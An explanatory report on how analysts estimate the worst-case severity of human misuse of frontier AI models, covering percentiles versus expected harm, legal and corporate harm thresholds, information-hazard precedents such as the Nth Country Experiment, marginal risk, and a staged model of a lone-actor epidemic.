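# Estimating the worst-case severity of misuse of frontier AI models

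## What a worst-case estimate measures

A worst-case estimate is an attempt to put a number, or a range, on the harm from a rare, very large event involving misuse of a frontier model, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on essential services. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most people use them for ordinary work such as writing software or summarising research, but a few try to use them to hurt others. Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, so the term excludes accidents and harm that an AI system starts itself. Governments, developers and insurers want to know how bad misuse could get, and they worry most about events of this kind.

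People usually need a worst-case estimate when a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can help with a dangerous task. The test doesn't measure how much harm could follow, so somebody has to judge that separately. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) gives an example. If a study found that an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to make an influenza virus, how much more likely would a major epidemic become?

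*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about misuse: whether a model can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A pre-release test can answer the first question, and a more careful test can provide some evidence on the second. Even complete answers to all three would show only how likely the misuse is, not how much harm it would cause.

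### Severity, probability and uplift

Severity is the size of the harm if an event happens, in deaths, injuries or money. Probability is the chance of the event over a stated period. Expected harm is the sum of probability times severity across every possible outcome. It equals the average loss over very many repetitions of the same period.

These quantities can lie far apart for a single risk. Righetti studied one narrow scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He puts the deaths from such an epidemic, if it took off, at 2.5 million, with a 90% interval (a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 100,000 to 10 million. He puts the chance of one at 0.15% a year, and the expected harm at about 2,000 deaths a year. A newspaper could print "2.5 million" or "2,000" and be faithful to the same report. (The central figures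 multiply to 3,750, not 2,000. Righetti simulated the whole range of inputs, and the middle of a simulated product need not equal the product of the middles.)

The 0.15% is a baseline, the risk without the AI help in question. Righetti then supposes that AI systems pass two thresholds, one for coaching people in laboratory skills and one for helping them plan an attack, and that nobody adds new safeguards. The yearly probability rises to about 1% and the expected harm to 14,000 deaths a year. Uplift, the increase over the baseline that the AI model gives an attacker, adds 12,000 expected deaths a year in this calculation. All of the increase comes from the higher probability, because the estimated deaths per epidemic are 2.5 million in both cases. An AI model can make a catastrophe more likely without making it larger, and a report on severity alone would not show this change.

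The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new AI laws, one test for biological and chemical risk compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. As free tools improve, a new model may show a large uplift over that fixed baseline while adding little to what an attacker could already get just before its release. If the baseline is instead updated as new tools come out, each release shows only a small uplift over the one before, and no single release appears responsible for the total.

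### Four figures that all go by the name "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean several things, as a hypothetical attack shows. Suppose analysts agree that the attack, if it happens, would kill 100 people with probability 90%, 10,000 people with probability 9%, and 1,000,000 people with probability 1%. Suppose also that the attack has a 2% chance of happening in any year.

In the example, the worst imaginable outcome is 1,000,000 deaths because that is the highest figure among the listed outcomes. A real attack comes with no such list, so the estimate depends on what the analyst can imagine. It is useful for checking that a plan has not left something out, but much less useful for ranking risks, because someone can imagine a catastrophic version of nearly any risk.

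A British emergency planner would more likely write down 10,000. The UK government assesses the country's most serious risks in an internal document and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked the departments concerned for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) explicitly warns against reading the reasonable worst case as the most likely course of events. The actual outcome could also be worse. For a future pandemic, planners assume that half the population falls ill, and the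 government accepts that the real share could be higher.

Officials score the likelihood of the scenario separately from its impact. They estimate likelihood over two years for malicious acts and over five for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats change faster. The likelihood bands run from under 0.2% to over 25%. For malicious risks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition. They score impact from 1 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, based on seven kinds of harm, including deaths and damage to international relations.

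Under this procedure, the chance that the invented attack happens within two years and kills at least 10,000 people is about 0.4%, which falls in the second-lowest band. The chance that it kills a million is about 0.04%, well within the lowest band, and a planner could fairly discard that version as a highly unlikely extreme. But the published definition has no numerical cut-off, so a colleague who kept it would be applying the same rule. The purpose is proportionate preparation, such as stockpiles and response teams, and rough agreement on scale may be enough for that.

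A high percentile is more exact. The 95th percentile is the value that the outcome stays at or below in 95% of cases, and for the invented attack it is 10,000. It agrees with the planner's choice only because of the way the example is built, and the 99.5th percentile would be 1,000,000. A reader also has to know what the percentile ranges over. Righetti's scenario with AI coaching has at least three 95th percentiles:

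- If an epidemic starts, the 95th percentile of deaths is 10 million.
- The 95th percentile of *expected* deaths per year is 305,000. The spread here reflects doubt about the inputs to the calculation.
- The 95th percentile of deaths that actually occur in a given year is zero, because at a probability of about 1% some 99 years in 100 pass without such an epidemic.

Insurers use the probable maximum loss, roughly the largest loss they expect at a chosen level of rarity, such as once in 250 years, to decide how much capital to hold and how much risk to pass on to other insurers. Definitions vary between firms, and the figure covers only what their policies would pay out. At 2% a year, the invented attack happens about once in 50 years, and a version with 10,000 deaths or more about once in 500. An insurer would therefore base its estimate on the attack that kills 100 if it looks at the once-in-250-years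 event, and on the one that kills 10,000 if it looks at the once-in-1,000-years event.

None of the four is the mean, which for a single attack is

0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 90 + 900 + 10,000 = 10,990 deaths.

The rarest outcome accounts for 10,000 of the 10,990 expected deaths, while the median is 100. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore honestly report very different figures, one saying that such an attack would typically kill 100 people and the other that it could kill 1,000,000. Some of the public disagreement about AI misuse may well arise this way, and it would go away if both sides published their full distributions.

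The choice of figure also affects whether an analyst notices what an AI model has changed. Suppose that a new model raises the chance that the invented attack kills a million people from 1% to 2%, and lowers the chance that it kills 10,000 from 9% to 8%. The median, 95th percentile and maximum stay at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 deaths, but the mean, or expected harm, rises from 10,990 to 20,890. This is a strong reason for a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile to look at expected harm, since the other three figures would show no uplift.

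The mean depends heavily on the probability with the least evidence behind it. If the chance of a million deaths were 0.1% instead of 1%, with the difference going to the middle outcome, the mean would drop to 2,080. We could not distinguish 0.1% from 1% using a record of a few dozen attacks. Rare, very large outcomes form the tail of the distribution, and most of the hard argument about expected harm concerns the tail.

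### Where developers and legislators draw the line

Companies and legislatures have also set thresholds for how large a harm must be before special duties begin, and these thresholds differ widely.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as an outcome in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or in which economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) gave the same dollar figure but said "many individuals" instead of thousands. The definition may change again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but was still applying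 its thresholds in September.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two definitions at once, and their monetary thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

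The lower one follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026. The act covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's paraphrase leaves out the injuries, which in many attacks would outnumber the deaths. The act also sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

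New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments rebuilt the act largely on California's model, so summaries that give the figure as 100 are out of date. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers have begun to use the legal thresholds too. Stephen Casper, a co-author of a Harvard Kennedy School study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group counts an incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because certain frontier AI laws use those thresholds.

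Every version of the invented attack exceeds California's threshold, and one in ten exceeds OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. California's definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". On a plain reading, a long campaign of small computer frauds could therefore cost far more than $1 billion and never count. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such condition.

An analyst must also decide what to compare with a severity line. Righetti concludes that his scenario with AI coaching would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he takes to be $100 billion, a low reading of "hundreds of billions". More importantly, his $100 billion is an expected loss, since he converts the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year into money. OpenAI's definition concerns the size of a harm that occurs. An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths is far over the line by that measure,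 with or without AI, so an analyst would learn nothing about the model from the comparison. Righetti's use of the line is probably more helpful for deciding on safeguards, but it departs from OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI performance at which it requires added safeguards, and it acts on them without waiting for a count of expected deaths. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it weighs the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards, and it does not deploy a model if it considers that remaining risk unacceptable. It treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

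In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, which meant stronger safeguards for its release. It based that decision on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A threshold of this kind doesn't specify a number of deaths or dollar losses. To connect it with the severity line, an analyst has to estimate how often such an ability would lead to harm and how severe that harm would be.

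## Why information needs different methods from a substance

The tail of a distribution is easier to estimate when something physical limits it. For a dangerous substance, analysts start with an inventory of how much could escape. They use a dispersal model to estimate how much would reach people at each distance, then a dose-response curve to estimate what share of those people would be harmed. Each step can be wrong, but the amount released can't exceed the inventory, so the casualty estimate always has an upper limit.

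### How a chemical plant works out its worst case

In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. The US Congress responded with several laws. Under one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires any facility with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical to file a risk management plan. About 15,000 facilities had filed by April 2000, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a proposed rule on who should see the results.

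For the worst case, a facility assumes that one vessel or pipe fails and releases the most it could hold. If two vessels are connected by a closed valve, EPA guidance tells the facility to count only one. A smaller vessel can be the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the site boundary, because the aim is to find the release that travels furthest. The facility may count the effect of a dike around the tank, but not of equipment that needs power or a person to operate it. It must also assume a light wind and very stable air, unless it has other data for its site. It then reports the distance at which the chemical falls to a concentration set by regulation, and the number of people who live within that distance.

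The plan ends there and does not estimate deaths. Suppose a plant stores 50 tonnes in one tank, the model gives a distance of three miles, and 20,000 people live within that distance. If a dose-response curve implied an average 2% chance of death across the area, the estimate would be 400 deaths. An inspector could check the 50 tonnes, and the owner could lower the estimate by storing less. A sceptic who found the single-vessel assumption too mild could instead use the total quantity on the site, which would still be finite.

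An estimate based on the accident record alone would have been much less alarming. Facilities under the rule reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, and those accidents killed 33 people. The physical method lets an analyst estimate the harm from an event far larger than any in those five years.

The method is already harder to apply to an infectious agent, because the agent multiplies after its release and the starting quantity is a poor guide to the final toll. Epidemiologists replace the dispersal model with a model of how infection spreads from person to person. The number of people who can catch the disease still sets an upper limit on the toll.

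### What goes missing when the hazard is information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables somebody to cause it. Misuse of an AI model is mostly of the second kind. Bostrom also distinguishes detailed data, such as a blueprint, from a bare idea, such as knowing that a certain weapon is possible. Drawing attention to facts that are already known can also be a hazard, he adds.

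The first difference is that the inventory at the source doesn't limit how much harm copies of information could do. A plant that sells half its stock has half left, but a person who emails a document to a thousand people still has the document, and so do the recipients.

Unlike a substance that can be drained from a tank, a file cannot be recalled once strangers have saved it. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a user or retrain the model, but the user keeps any answers the model has already given. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can no longer restrict or change the copies people have downloaded.

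The harm that information adds depends on what is already published, which has no parallel for chemicals. A second copy of a manual that every library already holds adds almost nothing, whereas a second full tank of a chemical makes a bad accident worse. The analyst therefore has to subtract the harm that was already possible with published information. For a chemical plant, the baseline is having no chemical on site.

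Finally, a toxic gas harms whoever breathes it, but instructions cause harm only if a reader decides to act on them and succeeds. The analyst therefore has no dose-response curve to use, and has to estimate, without help from physics, how many readers would try and how many would succeed.

### A formula for the added harm

Those considerations lead to a different calculation:

added harm per year = people able to use the information × share who try each year × rise in success rate × harm per success

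Suppose that 1,000,000 people could use a model's help for some kind of attack and that one in a million of them tries each year. The model raises the chance of success from 1% to 11%, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × (0.11 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 100 added deaths per year.

In this example, there is one attempt a year. Without the model, an attempt succeeds about once a century, which comes to 10 expected deaths a year. With the model, an attempt succeeds about once in nine years, which raises expected deaths to 110 a year.

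If ten million people could use the help, the added harm would be 1,000 deaths a year. That total could keep rising with the number of attempts, because information doesn't run out as it is used. A single attack would still cause 1,000 deaths, however, since an unlimited supply of information doesn't by itself make any one attack larger.

The share who try is probably the least reliable number in the formula. Nobody can check it directly, as an inspector can check a tank, and one in ten million is about as easy to defend as one in a million. Using the lower figure would cut the estimate from 100 deaths to 10. The success rate can at least be partly tested by experiment, and published risk models break it into stages and estimate each one.

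The short formula also assumes that the model changes only the success rate. If easier attacks lead more people to try, the analyst has to calculate the total expected harm with and without the model and subtract. Suppose two people a year try instead of one. The expected harm with the model is then 2 × 0.11 × 1,000, or 220 deaths, and subtracting the original 10 gives an added harm of 210. Doubling the attempts more than doubles the added harm, because the second attacker also has the higher success rate and would not have tried without the model.

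The physical methods apply again to the last factor, the harm per success. Once someone succeeds, the harm spreads through air, infection or the loss of a service, and the analyst needs a model of that process. An attack on a chemical plant requires the same calculation as before, with the plant's inventory and a dispersal model, while an epidemic requires a model of contagion. Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million deaths belongs in this factor.

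### Why cyberattacks are different

A plan for a biological or chemical attack is useless until somebody obtains materials and does physical work with them. But a working cyberattack program is both information and a finished weapon, which its owner can copy for free and run against thousands of computers.

The formula therefore needs another factor, the number of attempts per attacker. Suppose the one attacker a year in the example makes 1,000 attempts, the success rate again rises from 1% to 11%, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The added loss is 1,000 × 0.10 × $50,000, or $5 million a year. An AI model that carries out the steps of an attack without guidance would increase the number of attempts further, because the attacker's working hours would no longer limit them.

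The possible harm still has some limit. An attack that depends on a particular flaw can reach only the machines that have it, and their number falls as owners install the patch. Defenders can use the same information to fix the flaw, so wide publication sometimes makes an attack less useful, whereas it doesn't stop a chemical formula from working.

Shared software also makes extreme losses more likely. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a damaging break-in this year and the break-ins are unrelated, about 10 firms will suffer one. If all the firms depend on the same program and a single flaw would expose every one of them, there is a 99% chance that none is hit and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are hit together. The expected number is 10 in both cases. If the shared failure takes the firms offline for five days and each loses $200,000 a day, the total loss is $1 billion, the figure in California's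 law. The estimate depends on how the firms are connected, which a test of the AI model can't measure.

### More attackers, or worse attacks

An AI model could help many people do what only experts can do now, or it could help the experts do something worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in Washington in June 2025 where more than 50 specialists discussed both possibilities. Several thought that general-purpose models could enable more people to do expert work, because people with less training can get knowledge and help with problems from them. Others were more concerned that specialised biological design tools might increase the harm a skilled group could attempt. Some participants doubted that anybody could say how fast either would happen, partly because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, a long-disputed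 subject.

The two kinds of help can produce the same expected harm with very different worst cases. In the example above, a wider pool of capable attackers added 100 deaths a year and left the largest attack at 1,000 deaths. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 experts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, which makes one attempt a century on average. Half of their attempts succeed with or without AI, but AI raises the deaths per success from 1,000 to 21,000. The added harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 20,000, or 100 deaths a year.

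The two situations have the same expected harm, so an analyst who reported only that figure would miss that they need different remedies. Checks on ordinary users might catch many of the novices, while a tool that only experts can use requires control over who gets access. Righetti's scenario, in which AI raised only the probability, is an example of the first situation.

The distinction isn't absolute, because a beginner who reaches an expert's level can also cause as much harm as an expert. If that beginner could previously have killed ten people, both the chance of success and the harm from a successful attack increase. The most harm anyone in the world could cause stays the same, so a worst-case estimate has to specify whether it describes the maximum for one person or for the world.

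### The Nth Country Experiment

Governments tried to measure the danger of information well before AI. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, assigned a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. According to Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the aim was to find out whether capable physicists who knew nothing of weapons work could produce a credible design. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next acquire the bomb.

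The laboratory began with two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and worked half-time on the problem. Robert Selden joined in March 1965. The physicists had to avoid all classified material and record where their information came from. They could request calculations and technical support only in writing, through a committee. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, the managers feared that even "raised eyebrows" might reveal something. The physicists also recorded possible leaks in their own building, including a colleague's unusual paperweight, and never asked him about it.

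The designers submitted a final design in 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory gave it a hypothetical test in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that Frank told them their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But the laboratory's reviewers got different results using computer codes that the designers didn't have, and wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The US government still withholds the main conclusions, so outsiders can't weigh the reviewers' doubts against Dobson's account.

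The experiment deliberately excluded manufacture and procurement by telling the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape. It therefore doesn't prove that public information is enough to make a bomb, though people often cite it as proof. Frank named the production of material as one of the two major technical problems for a country that wanted a small stockpile. An appendix on costs estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, need several hundred staff, and cost some $10 million a year to run. In terms of the formula, the experiment showed a high success rate for one step, but the success rate for the whole task stayed close to zero for anyone without a state's resources.

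It is also weak evidence of what ordinary people could do. When somebody asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The committee also helped them by standing in for the support staff who would have run experiments in a real programme. But the three worked mostly part-time and could not discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues, so a determined government might have been faster.

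For work on AI, the experiment is best read as a measurement of the baseline, which is how far skilled people could get without secrets. It gives no estimate of uplift because it had no comparison group with extra help. The participants got as far as they did partly because, unlike the wartime designers, they already knew that a bomb was possible. Bostrom counts this kind of bare idea as a hazard on its own.

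### The worst-case estimate as a hazard

Worst-case estimates for chemical plants later became an information problem. Congress had said the public should be able to see the risk management plans, and the EPA considered posting them online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the country's plants anonymously and choose a target. The EPA posted the plans without the sections with the worst-case results. In August 1999 Congress exempted those sections from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year and ordered two studies, one of the added risk of crime and one of the safety benefits.

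The risk study, the Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000), called the threat of a deliberate chemical release "real and credible". No terrorist or other criminal had yet caused one at an American industrial plant, but police had twice in two years caught domestic groups planning one. The study found that posting the data online would increase the risk by offering "one-stop shopping" to somebody comparing 15,000 sites.

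Justice officials ranked the estimates of damage to the surrounding community as the most sensitive data, above the description of the release and well above the information on safety equipment. They were therefore most reluctant to put online the figures from which neighbours could learn the most about the danger.

The department acknowledged that much of the underlying material was already public. It argued, however, that turning the scattered facts into an equivalent list required some technical background, and that using the finished database would not. In the formula, publication would raise the number of people able to use the information, even though it revealed few new facts. Officials also worried about anonymity, which might affect the share who try. The agencies' joint summary of the study ranks these dangers but does not estimate how many more attacks to expect or how many people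 they might kill.

The EPA's own study covered the benefits and relied on much the same mechanism. Local committees held paper records on about 560,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals but received only about 3,500 requests a year. The public was at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on Scorecard, a campaign group's website that ranked polluters. The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably reduce accidents significantly, because neighbours and journalists would put pressure on the plants. If convenience matters that much to residents, it presumably matters to at least some attackers, so the two studies support each other on this point even though they recommend opposite things.

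The agencies decided to slow access. They proposed at least 50 reading rooms where visitors who showed identification could read the paper files of up to ten plants a month and take notes, but not make copies. Less sensitive items would go online. The Department of Justice's *Chemical Hazard Information* page later offered the public read-only access of this kind. The restriction applied to the form of the data more than to the facts, since local officials could still describe a worst case to residents in their own words, though many were too worried about the penalties to do so.

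### Useful, unique and worth restricting

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and other geographic data from public view. Two of them then asked the research organisation RAND whether this made sense. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarises the study, which examined what an attacker would need to know and what the government was publishing.

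They proposed three tests. The first, usefulness, is whether the information would help somebody choose a target or plan an attack. The second, uniqueness, is whether the same person could get it elsewhere, including by visiting the site. The third compares the security gained by a restriction with the harm to everybody else, such as sailors who need charts and emergency crews who need maps.

The team identified 465 federal sources and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. At most 37 of these (under 6%) looked potentially useful to an attacker. At most six (under 1%) looked both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government, which often had similar or better information.

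The team deliberately chose the datasets most likely to be a problem, so the percentages do not apply to federal data in general. The share across everything the agencies published was presumably even lower. Analysts also made the judgements by imagining attackers, and nobody tested whether having a given dataset would help a person plan better.

A more important limit is that the full RAND study excluded sensitive information that somebody might create by combining data from different sources. Harmless datasets could each pass all three tests and still be revealing when combined. This was the Justice Department's concern four years earlier, and it is also a large part of what people fear from an AI model that can gather and explain scattered facts. The RAND results are therefore good evidence that a single public document seldom matters much to an attacker, but weak evidence about a tool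 that reads all the documents.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The uniqueness test has become central to the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. In their view, showing that a model will answer a dangerous question proves little if a web search gives the same answer.

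Kapoor and colleagues set out the steps for a proper assessment. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues compared published studies with this standard and found that for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was not sufficient to establish the marginal risk.

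This demand is sound as far as it goes, and the added-harm formula meets it by using the rise in the success rate instead of the rate itself. However, a lack of good evidence for an increase is not evidence that there was none. Participants at the Washington meeting complained that testing lagged behind the technology. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of them pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. As a result, even a correctly conducted assessment can describe models that few people still use.

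Others put more weight on the fact that nobody can take back an open release. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some future models the danger could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness. A developer that delays a release can still publish the model later if it turns out to be safe, so on this view it should wait for good evidence before an open release, even when its best guess of the marginal risk is low.

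Marginal risk also shares the weakness of any baseline that moves with each release, and the problem can arise even when models are released together. Suppose two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would raise the success rate in the earlier example from 1% to 11%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because the other is already available. Yet together the two releases have added 100 expected deaths a year. Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a developer deciding on one release, provided the other model would have come out anyway. A government estimating how much harm to prepare for needs to compare the current world with one in which neither model exists.

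## Models that break an attack into stages

The formula for added harm has a single number for the chance that an attack succeeds. There are too few past attacks to estimate that number directly, but there is often some evidence about each step an attacker has to get right. In a staged risk model, the analyst splits the attack into these steps, estimates the chance of success at each one and multiplies the results. Nuclear engineers used this method long before anyone applied it to AI.

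The analyst first chooses a scenario, specifying who attacks, what they attack and how. The analyst then lists the steps of the attack and gives each one a distribution of possible values, because a single best guess would hide the uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The recorded results give a median and a 90% interval. To estimate what an AI model adds, the analyst changes the distributions for the steps it would affect and runs the simulation again.

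In such a model, small improvements at each step can greatly raise the overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%. But if one of the ten steps has only a 5% chance of success, even perfect help with the other nine can't raise the overall chance above 5%. Much of the argument about AI misuse is about whether such a step exists and whether AI can help with it.

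### An epidemic started by one person

Righetti applies the method to a single scenario, in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
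- the share of those who would also cope with everything outside the laboratory, including the police
- the share who would want to do it in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table gives his central values. Where it lists two, the second applies once AI systems pass his thresholds for laboratory coaching and attack planning.

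| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Product: completed attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

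(Righetti's results tables label the operational row as the share "caught or stopped", but his discussion of the parameter treats these figures as success rates. His summary table also has 33% where the later ones have 26%.)

The bottom row adds up to about 0.8 completed attacks a century today and 5.7 with AI. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic in both cases, so the central values imply a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. His simulation produces almost the same estimates, 0.15% today (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (90% interval 0.15% to about 13%).

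On these figures, about three quarters of today's risk comes from the 150,000 biologists. With AI, about 60% comes from the science graduates. In the simulation, AI increases the number of people able to make a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but it increases the risk only sevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

Each threshold is a possible result of a future experiment. An AI system passes the first if a randomised trial shows that it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It passes the second if graduates using it write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 RAND study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

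Only one change in the table comes directly from such an experiment, the rise from 1% to 11% for science graduates. The others are Righetti's judgements. He doubles the biologists' success rate because a tool that helps beginners this much would probably help experts too. He leaves operational success unchanged because he assumes that better planning cancels out the lower ability of the people who now reach that stage. He also doubles the share of non-biologists who would try, since an easier attack might tempt more people.

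Without that last judgement, the central values give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives, which no test of an AI model's abilities could confirm.

Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps someone identify a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises to 30%, and the estimated death toll of such an epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, with an interval that reaches 100 million. The yearly probability rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. AI makes the catastrophe both larger and more likely, and most of the extra harm comes from the increase in size.

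### How good the inputs are

Righetti's best evidence is for the number of people. He multiplies the number of Americans who earn the relevant degrees each year by the number of year groups still of working age, removes those who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. When he wrote the report, Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well novices do such work. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success for highly skilled people at 55% to 75%, while a large survey by the Forecasting Research Institute implied about 11% for biologists. Righetti settled on 20%, with an interval of 5% to 50%.

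One difficulty is that success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past plots and the survey that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The survey answers implied that 63% of successes among science graduates would come from people who worked at it for at least a year. An AI model that helped only these persistent people would therefore add little to the total number of successes. To change the total much, it would have to help people who quit after three to six months.

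The evidence about motives is the weakest. Righetti counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 per million people a year. Publicly known plots against American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million. Survey answers for biologists ranged from 1 to 100 per million. He treats these as an upper bound and chooses 0.3 per million.

He had good reason to discount the top of that range, 100 per million. Combined with his other central values, it would imply two completed attacks a year by biologists alone and an epidemic every two or three years, which has not happened. The bottom of the range, 1 per million, is harder to dismiss and would raise the baseline from 0.16% to 0.44% a year.

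Righetti bases his estimate of deaths on natural epidemics, for which data is plentiful. Most of the estimates he compares give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a few enormous events account for most of the mean. The upper end of his own interval is 10 million deaths, about half his figure for Covid-19. One simulated epidemic in twenty should kill more people than that, and a planner interested in the worst case would want to know how many more.

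The upper end of the results depends mostly on two parameters, the biologists' willingness to try and the deaths per epidemic. Each ranges over a factor of 100, while the number of biologists ranges over a factor of 10 and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic over a factor of 4. High values also have a larger effect in combination. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

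### Why the central figures do not multiply

Multiplying a yearly chance of 0.15% by a toll of 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, but Righetti reports 2,000. A simulation can produce such a gap when its inputs and results are given as medians, because the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Both have a median of 2, and 2 × 2 = 4. But the nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, and their median is 9. With independent inputs, the mean of the product does equal the product of the means. Each input here has a mean of 4, and the products have a mean of 16.

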